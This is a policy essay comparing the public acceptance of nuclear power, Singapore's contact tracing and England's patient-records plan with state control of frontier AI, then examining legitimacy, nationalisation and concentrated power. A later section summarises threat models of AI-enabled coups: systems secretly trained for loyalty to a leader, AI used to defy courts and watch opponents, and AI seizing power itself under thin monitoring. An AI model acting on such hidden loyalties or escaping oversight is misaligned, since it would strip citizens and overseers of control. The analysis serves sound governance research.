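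French support for nuclear power has grown quickly in recent years, largely because of politics and energy supply rather than the reactors themselves. In 2022, 50% agreed that France should go on building nuclear plants, more than double the average before the recent rise, according to Echo du Mardi's *Les Français plus que jamais favorables à l'énergie nucléaire* (2023). Brugidou and Bouillet, who both work for EDF, found a 15-point rise in support between June 2021 and June 2022 in *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion* (2023). They attribute this to a presidential campaign that made energy an issue, and to the war in Ukraine, which raised prices and exposed Europe's dependence on Russian gas. Most French people still thought an underground waste site was dangerous for people living nearby. Brouard's *A Campaign Effect* (2014) found that support had also risen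 during an earlier election campaign, less than a year after the Fukushima disaster, because the main conservative party and its allies turned the nuclear debate to their advantage.

### Japan's quiet towns

Japan's reactors belong to private power companies, but the state planned the expansion of nuclear power, regulated the plants and helped find sites. Laws passed in 1974 taxed electricity and sent part of the money to towns that accepted power stations. The payments built roads, schools and sports halls in places that were losing their young people, and might have seemed to outsiders to have bought the towns' consent.

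In *Site Fights*, the political scientist Daniel Aldrich used evidence from close to 500 Japanese municipalities to study how the towns were chosen, and found that planners deliberately picked communities that were poorly organised and unlikely to resist. In a summary of the book, Aldrich argues that technical criteria only partly explained the choices, and that poverty, minority populations and party loyalty did not explain them. Planners avoided places with strong civil society, meaning the clubs, unions and associations through which people can organise. They had good reason to, because projects were less likely to be completed where these groups were stronger, according to an abstract of Aldrich's quoted by the economist Chris Blattman.

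Japan's subsidies for nuclear plant sites look more effective than they were, because planners mostly offered them where they expected little trouble. Even there, they worked less well over time. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plant Siting* notes that finding a site took longer and longer despite the payments, and that opponents defeated some plans. When protests broke out, the authorities could also expropriate land and send in the police.

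In the Swiss waste survey, money changed people's answers, and a current case in Japan suggests it can also change how neighbours treat each other. In 2020 the mayor of Suttsu, a fishing town of fewer than 3,000 people, applied for a survey to see whether the area could hold Japan's most radioactive waste. The first stage brought up to 2 billion yen, or more than 660,000 yen (about $6,500 at the time) for each resident. Five years later, according to Scienceline, the proposal still divided the town so bitterly that old friends had stopped speaking.

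### After Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at three reactors in Fukushima. Officials and companies had long encouraged the belief that a serious accident could not happen in Japan, which *New Challenges After Fukushima* (Feldhoff, 2013) calls the nuclear safety myth. The disaster destroyed that belief, and because the authorities had promised safety rather than low risk, one accident was enough to prove them wrong. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Japanese people who wanted to rely less on nuclear power rose from 44% shortly after the accident to 70% a year later.

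The East-West Center describes how citizens who had tacitly supported Japan's nuclear programme for decades began to measure radiation themselves, much as American scientists had once done by collecting teeth. Huge crowds demonstrated in Tokyo in 2012, and Japan had no reactor running for almost two years from September 2013.

Japan's nuclear safety agency had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In September 2012 the government replaced it with a separate regulator, the main reform and the same one the United States had made in 1974. The payments to host towns continued, and *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster Sparks Renewed Activism* reports Aldrich's observation that nobody was even discussing changes to them.

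In February 2023, about twelve years after the Fukushima disaster, a poll by the *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper, found 51% in favour of restarting idle reactors. This was the first majority since the disaster, and it came when electricity bills were rising. In its energy plan of February 2025, the government dropped its aim of reducing the country's dependence on nuclear power. In January 2026 TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant.

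Support is weaker near the plant. A survey by Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, found in October 2025 that 60% of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. TEPCO had promised the prefecture 100 billion yen over ten years. The governor approved the restart anyway, with the prefectural assembly's backing. Over fourteen years, safer rules or worries about bills had made Japanese people as a whole more willing to use nuclear power, but most of the plant's neighbours still did not trust TEPCO after its earlier failure.

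### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Reactors lose public acceptance mainly through accidents. A data system can lose it even when it works perfectly, if the government uses the data for a new purpose. This is usually called function creep, the gradual spread of data or powers beyond the purpose people accepted them for.

In March 2020, Singapore launched TraceTogether, a phone app and later also a small device that recorded which users had been near each other, so that officials could trace people exposed to COVID-19. Ministers said the data was for contact tracing only. Privacy worries kept use low at first, but it rose to almost 80% of residents after the government gave further assurances and decided to require TraceTogether at places such as shopping malls, according to Manila Bulletin's *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data*.

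A member of parliament then asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (Tan, 2021), a junior minister answered on 4 January 2021 that the criminal procedure law allowed the police to obtain any data for an investigation, including TraceTogether's. This power already existed, and the government had promised something that the law did not guarantee. It changed the app's privacy statement that day. *TraceTogether and police investigations*, a speech by the opposition politician Giam, reproduces the versions from before and after the change.

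Singapore's government admitted its error four days after the disclosure, in a statement from the ministry for digital affairs (MDDI, *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021). On 1 February it brought an urgent bill to parliament that restricted police use of the data to serious offences (MDDI, *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*, 2021). Police had asked for the data only once, for a murder in May 2020 (Shanmugam, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*). Singapore shut the system down in 2023.

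Use of TraceTogether is a poor guide to how much trust the government lost, because people needed it to go shopping and could hardly stop using it even if they felt deceived. The damage probably did not last, since Singaporeans ranked highest in the 2025 Ipsos survey of trust in governments to regulate AI. A quick admission, a binding law, the small scale of the breach and Singaporeans' already high trust in their government may all have helped.

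The new law also gave the police a narrower version of the access people had objected to. It could have banned police use altogether, as the original promise implied.

### England's patient records

Officials halted England's care.data programme before any data breach occurred. The National Health Service (NHS) had planned to copy records from family doctors, link them with hospital records and make them available for research and planning. Patients would be included unless they objected. According to Pulse, a magazine for doctors, the halt came on 18 February 2014, days before the copying was due to begin. Kelsey (2014), in *NHS England acts in response to concerns about information sharing*, explained that patients needed more time to learn about the plan and their right to object.

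According to SC Magazine's *NHS England single patient database scrapped*, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had both criticised the programme, and people feared that insurers and drug companies would be able to buy the data. Almost a year after the pause, NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015) confirmed that the opt-out was not yet working and that the programme had collected no data from family doctors. For other NHS data, the body in charge later admitted that it had failed to act on objections from as many as 700,000 patients.

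The health secretary ordered two independent reviews in September 2015, according to the NHS's *Review of health and care data security and consent*. The government closed the care.data programme on 6 July 2016, the day both were published, but said in the same statement that it remained committed to sharing data (Digital Health, *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review*, 2016). The official report on the Iraq war came out the same day, and The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* suggested that ministers hoped nobody would notice.

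The following year, the UK government tried to restore trust by setting out new standards in *Your data better security better choice better care*. The measures listed in CCG Alert (2017) include a legal footing for the National Data Guardian, who speaks for patients on the use of their records, and severe penalties for anyone who deliberately identifies people from anonymous data. A national opt-out followed in 2018. But when the NHS tried again to collect family doctors' records in 2021, more than a million people opted out in one month, and the government postponed that plan too.

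Singapore's programme continued after an actual breach of its promise, but fear of a breach was enough to end England's. People in England could easily opt out without affecting their own treatment, and the critics included family doctors, whom patients trusted. Opt-outs made distrust visible and let it affect the programme. A government would learn more about whether people accept an AI programme by giving them a free choice than by counting users who cannot refuse.

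### The cases side by side

| Programme | Main source of acceptance | Shock | Outcome | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Trust in experts, Cold War rivalry, secrecy | Fallout dispute, then Three Mile Island | Congress abolished the commission; support fell for two decades | Separate regulator in 1975; support recovered by the 2020s |
| French nuclear power | Agreement among parties, trust in engineers, energy independence | Plogoff; foreign accidents | One plant cancelled, programme continued | Transparency law in 2006, long after the main decisions |
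| Japanese nuclear power | Subsidies, quiet host towns, belief in total safety | Fukushima, 2011 | Mass protest; all reactors stopped for a time | Separate regulator in 2012; national support back by 2023, local doubts remain |
| TraceTogether | Promise of limited use, then compulsion | Disclosure of police access, 2021 | System continued until 2023 | Apology within days, law within a month |
| care.data | Trust in the NHS | Fear of sale to companies, 2014 | Closed before it collected any records | New safeguards; mass opt-outs from the next plan |

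Five cases are too few to prove which remedies work, and the cases differ in many other ways. Still, America and Japan both separated the regulator from the promoter only after a crisis, and in both countries national support took more than a decade to return. Singapore's government corrected a much smaller failure within weeks. France never had a disaster at home, so nobody knows whether its public's trust would have survived one.

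### How far AI resembles these programmes

Frontier AI models are as hard for outsiders to judge as nuclear reactors, and data centres, like reactors, burden the people living nearby most. A developer that wants to avoid local opposition therefore has the same reason as Japan's planners to look for a county without active residents' groups.

Function creep is also a danger. The Pentagon arguably engaged in it when it applied the "supply chain risk" label, normally used for foreign threats, to Anthropic. A government with the power to block dangerous models could likewise be tempted to block models that generate criticism of it. TraceTogether suggests that a minister's promise not to do so would offer little protection unless it were written into law.

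The main difference is that people already use AI in their daily private lives. Households could not tell whether a reactor powered their lights, so people formed their opinions of nuclear power from news reports and official statements. Many people have their own experience of AI, good or bad, so a government would find it harder to influence their opinions. They would also notice if it restricted the technology. French families kept their electricity when Mitterrand cancelled the Plogoff nuclear plant, whereas the order against Anthropic in June 2026 took away a tool that people were using that day. Patients who opted out of care.data still saw the same doctor, but someone who gives up AI to keep their data private may fall behind at work.

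Private use also makes a broken promise more serious. TraceTogether recorded whom people had been near, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a state that owned the company would hold those conversations. England's experience with health records suggests that fear of misuse could drive people away even if officials never read them.

The order of events also differs. The Atomic Energy Commission owned everything from the start, and EDF had no private competitor whose reactors the French could compare with its own. A state that took over frontier AI now would inherit users who remember what the companies offered, and they would hold the state responsible if the service became slower, more expensive or more cautious.

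A nuclear reactor can run for forty years or more, so France needed public acceptance mainly while it was choosing sites and building. After that, having working plants was a reason to keep them. A frontier AI model is out of date within a year or so, and each successor needs new money, more electricity and perhaps more data. A state AI programme would therefore have to win acceptance repeatedly, and would have far less time to recover from a failure than Japan or America had.

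## Whether public acceptance makes concentrated control legitimate

A state AI programme might win public acceptance for every new model and still have no right to its power. This matters most under nationalisation or a single state project, because citizens would have nobody else to turn to if the government misused its control.

### The argument for public control

The democratic case for state direction runs roughly as follows:

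1. Decisions about frontier AI affect everybody, including people who never use it.
2. Anyone with that much power over other people should answer to them.
3. Voters can remove a government, but they cannot remove the head of a company.
4. A government can develop AI for public purposes that would never make a profit.
5. A government can protect dangerous models from thieves better than a company can.

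Therefore a democratic state has a better claim than a private firm to direct frontier AI.

The points about accountability are hard to dispute, but they support only giving elected officials the final decision, which a veto or a licensing system would do. The case for the state owning or running the laboratories has to rest on public purposes and security.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) make the argument from public purposes in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They point out that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI in humanity's interest, and argue that market incentives then took over. They would turn each company's research side into something like a national laboratory under Congress, and its data centres into local or regional utilities, like those that supply water. Public laboratories could refuse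 advertisers' money, train only on properly licensed material, and aim for useful tools instead of machines that replace people.

Schneier and Sanders propose taking over the companies only if investors give up on them, which they think is likely because models lose their value within months and competitors give similar ones away. Taking over a failed company would cost its shareholders little, so the property-rights objection to Senator Sanders's bill would hardly apply. But neither company has failed, and the article doesn't say what should happen if they become enormously profitable, when their power over everybody else would be greatest and the democratic argument strongest.

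The state does have an advantage in security. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, so none could be relied on to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone foreign intelligence services. However, a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), points out that a government could provide strong security to several private projects or require it of them. Security is therefore a reason for state involvement, but not necessarily for state ownership.

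### One nation or several

A national project would make decisions for all of humanity while answering to the voters of one country. Belfield therefore prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, and ranks it against the alternatives on seven properties.

| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
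| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to lead to conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate. If every property counts equally, private companies and a national project tie at 16 points each. Someone who prefers a national project must therefore care more about theft and accidents than about misuse and war.

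The allied partnership does well partly because several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse it. An American president who ignored the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would risk losing equipment and chips that the United States needs. But the partnership would leave out most of the world, since the countries Belfield mentions have about 1.1 billion people, roughly a seventh of the world's population.

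The partnership also compares less favorably with well-regulated companies than with the private projects in Belfield's table. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes that comparison. It predicts that an international project would reduce racing and improve security, but lists the concentration and abuse of power among the project's drawbacks.

### A project without rivals

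The main argument against a single project is that its controllers could use it to escape control by voters and courts. Forethought's 2024 note describes how competing laboratories limit one another. Their engineers know enough to recognise misconduct at a rival and have a reason to expose it. The laboratories also have to sell their best models to keep their customers, which gives other people access to those models. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would probably work more closely with the president, who would have more time to supervise one project than each of five.

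*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains why this matters more for AI than for other technologies. Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police officers and clerks, and any of them may refuse. AI systems that replaced these people might obey whoever controlled the systems. The report warns of AI systems built to be loyal to a leader, loyalties that developers secretly train into a system, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems.

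Suppose a president controls the only frontier project and a court orders part of it to close. The court has no troops and depends on officials to carry out its ruling. If AI systems under the president's command do most of those officials' work, the president can ignore the ruling at little risk. The same systems could help the president stay in power without cancelling the next election, by watching the opposition's organisers, looking for legal grounds to disqualify its candidates, and writing persuasive messages for every voter.

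The law could limit what a centralised project may do. But Forethought worries that such limits would be policies, which the people in charge could drop once the project was powerful, whereas competition restrains a company whether or not its leaders want it to. Forethought concludes that centralising Western development is "probably net bad", but stresses that this is very uncertain.

Readers of a forum copy of the note, *Should there be just one western AGI project*, raised an important objection. One commenter argued that every project is a gamble, and that a single dangerous system could do more harm than several safe ones could prevent. If each of n projects has the same independent chance p of building a catastrophic system, then:

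chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each project carried a 5% risk, a number made up for illustration, five projects would together carry a risk of about 23%. But this calculation counts projects, while the danger comes from risky attempts, and a single project could make many of them.

The note's defenders replied that one good laboratory could make the others safer by discovering how to make powerful AI reliable, or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous. The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. The defenders also conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. The case for a single project therefore gets stronger as models improve, but the danger of a coup also grows.

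A regulator that had to approve every large training run could reduce the number of gambles without merging the laboratories. The commenter thought regulation this strict would amount to centralisation anyway. But the difference matters for the danger of a coup, because licensed companies could still expose one another, while a nationalised project would have no rivals. Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project trains and safety-tests only the basic models, and several companies adapt them and sell them to the public.

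Some critics of the coup argument worry more about AI escaping human control than about people misusing it. But a coup would also make it easier for AI systems to seize power themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal of power and would have few people left to monitor them.

### Beetham's conditions

Whether public acceptance could answer these objections depends on what makes power legitimate. The German sociologist Max Weber defined legitimate power as power that the people involved believe to be legitimate, and most social scientists followed him. Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence "an almost unqualified disaster". If belief were enough, a government could make itself legitimate through propaganda, and the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 would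 have to be explained by poor public relations.

Beetham, a British political theorist, instead proposed three conditions for legitimacy. The table gives an AI example of a failure to meet each condition, using the names for these failures from GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*.

| Condition | Failure | How a state AI project might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers gain and use power according to established rules | Illegitimacy | A president takes over the laboratories without legal authority |
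| Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | The law is valid, but the project mainly benefits officials and contractors |
| People express their consent through actions | Delegitimation | Engineers resign and voters elect the project's opponents |

Even the condition about rules could be hard to apply in the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities needed for national defence. Read literally, it might allow the government to take so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the AI companies would remain private. Experts disagree about whether a president could do this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

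Beetham's condition about shared beliefs requires that people's values can justify the rules. It is easy to confuse with Weber's definition, which depends on whether people currently think the rules are legitimate. In Beetham's example, Britain's electoral system was losing legitimacy as its results matched the votes cast less closely, before most of the public paid attention. Suppose Congress authorised an AI project to defend the country, and officials secretly used it to monitor citizens. The project would lose legitimacy as soon as the monitoring began, even if its approval in the polls stayed at 80%.

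Beetham's third condition requires people, whatever their motives, to do something that their society recognises as giving consent, such as voting, signing a contract or swearing an oath. Silence and mere acceptance therefore do not meet it, and neither does a favourable answer to a pollster.

These conditions judge a government by its own society's standards, because Beetham wanted to explain how power works rather than prescribe how it should work everywhere. Other theorists do make claims about how power should work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes whether a social order is just from whether the state imposes it legitimately. On that view, a state AI project could cure diseases and share its profits fairly and still be illegitimate because of how the government imposed it.

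### Williams's principle

The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that the first task of a state is to provide order and safety. A state that terrorised its people would only replace one danger with another, so a state owes everyone it claims authority over a justification beyond its ability to force them. Their acceptance of that justification does not count if the power being justified produced it. Williams called this the critical theory principle.

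He admitted that it is hard to decide what power has "produced". Every government runs schools and gives speeches, and these influence what people think of it. One reasonable test is whether people would still accept the government's control if they could hear its critics and disagree safely. Nobody can run that test perfectly, but the experiments on hidden and uninformed opinion in China approximate parts of it.

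Williams also wanted to derive standards of legitimacy from politics itself, without relying on a prior moral theory. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle conflicts with this aim because it is a standard for judging how people come to hold their beliefs. If Aytac is right, the principle needs a separate defence, which may not be hard to find, since few people would treat a hostage's praise for the kidnapper as evidence in the kidnapper's favour.

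### A referendum, a dividend and an emergency

Suppose a country with a free press holds a referendum on a national AI laboratory, and 58% vote in favour. If the constitution allows such votes, the project meets Beetham's condition about rules. The public's belief in majority rule helps to justify the project, and the vote expresses consent. Williams's principle doesn't count against the result, because opponents were free to try to change people's minds. The United States has no national referendums, so the nearest equivalent would be an act of Congress that stayed in force through the next few elections.

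Even this consent has limits. The government still owes a justification to the 42% who voted against the laboratory, and on Williams's account no majority could authorise it to use AI to persecute them. Voters also approved only a particular project. If that project later gained the ability to manipulate public opinion, the government would need new consent, and would have to obtain it without using that ability.

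Suppose a ruler controls the news and pays every household a yearly dividend from a state AI company, and crowds cheer the ruler at a public ceremony. On a literal reading, the ruler might pass all three of Beetham's tests. The ruler's decrees make the payments lawful, most people sincerely believe that the company serves everyone, and Beetham counts public acclamation as consent in societies that treat it that way. Under Williams's principle, however, the cheering does little to make the ruler legitimate. Voters in a free country may reasonably support a government that makes them richer, but these households cannot find out how much the company earns, who else it pays, or what it does with their data. Some of them would probably approve even if they knew, but the ruler has prevented anyone from finding out how many.

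Consent during an emergency is the hardest case. Suppose an AI-enabled attack shuts down the power grid, and the legislature votes by a large majority to put every frontier laboratory under the president. The vote is lawful, nearly everybody wants safety, and elected representatives have consented. The attackers, not the government, caused the fear, so Williams's principle rules out this acceptance only if officials exaggerated the danger or hid evidence about it.

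Williams thought a state has to keep solving the problem of order as circumstances change, so a justification that is sound during an attack may not be sound two years later. Public approval in a crisis usually fades within months, while control of the laboratories might be very hard to undo. An emergency law could therefore expire unless the legislature voted to renew it. People who wanted to keep the power would then have to win a vote, though this would work only if the president could not use the laboratories to defy the legislature.

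### When a state no longer needs its citizens

All these tests assume that people can withdraw their consent and that the government will suffer if they do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could undermine this assumption without a coup. It claims that states have served their citizens tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need gave governments a reason to educate people and grant them rights, and it is why Levi's contingent consent can constrain a government.

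AI could weaken each of these ties. If it does most of the economy's work, it will generate most of the tax revenue, and a government will have less to gain from a healthy and educated population. If it does the work of soldiers and police officers, fewer people will be in a position to refuse an order. Surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts. Elections might continue, but officials would lose less by ignoring what voters wanted.

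Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from ordinary workers and consumers and 20% from AI companies. A general strike that halved ordinary economic activity would cost it 40% of its revenue. If the proportions were reversed, the same strike would cost it 10%, and AI systems could do much of the strikers' work.

In those conditions a share of the gains would become a grant the government could take away. Even if a law called the payment a right, citizens would have little power to enforce it against a government that did not need them. Alaskans could at least vote for a governor who promised to restore their reduced dividend. The plans for an AI fund would probably work as intended at first, while the government still depended on people's work and taxes, and then become less secure as people needed the payments more.

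Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Such states can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government. The evidence that oil wealth makes states less democratic is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Michael Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian, so many oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons.

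Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found oil there in 1969, and it remains one. The state saves much of its oil income in a fund that invests abroad, and governments aim to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year. Norway shows that a country can become rich from a resource without losing its democracy. It is weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, because the state still depends on its citizens, who staff hospitals and companies, pay high taxes and serve as conscripts. Nobody knows how Norwegian democracy would fare if machines did all of that.

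The political influence of retired people is a better reason to doubt that political power depends so heavily on economic usefulness. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democratic governments are often afraid to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. Although they live among working people who expect to need pensions themselves, their example shows that votes can protect people the economy does not need, perhaps only while officials and soldiers obey the winners of elections.

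In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, when in practice people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and governments and companies have to change course. The resistance to data centres is an early example. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. The two positions are compatible if resistance works now but becomes less effective as the state depends less on its citizens.

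*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, urges governments to pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The timing of checks on a state AI project matters for the same reason. Norway already had strong courts, unions and opposition parties when the oil money arrived, so its people did not have to ask a newly rich government for them. If a country built its AI project before it had independent courts and a free press, its people would have to ask for them from a government that might no longer need to agree.
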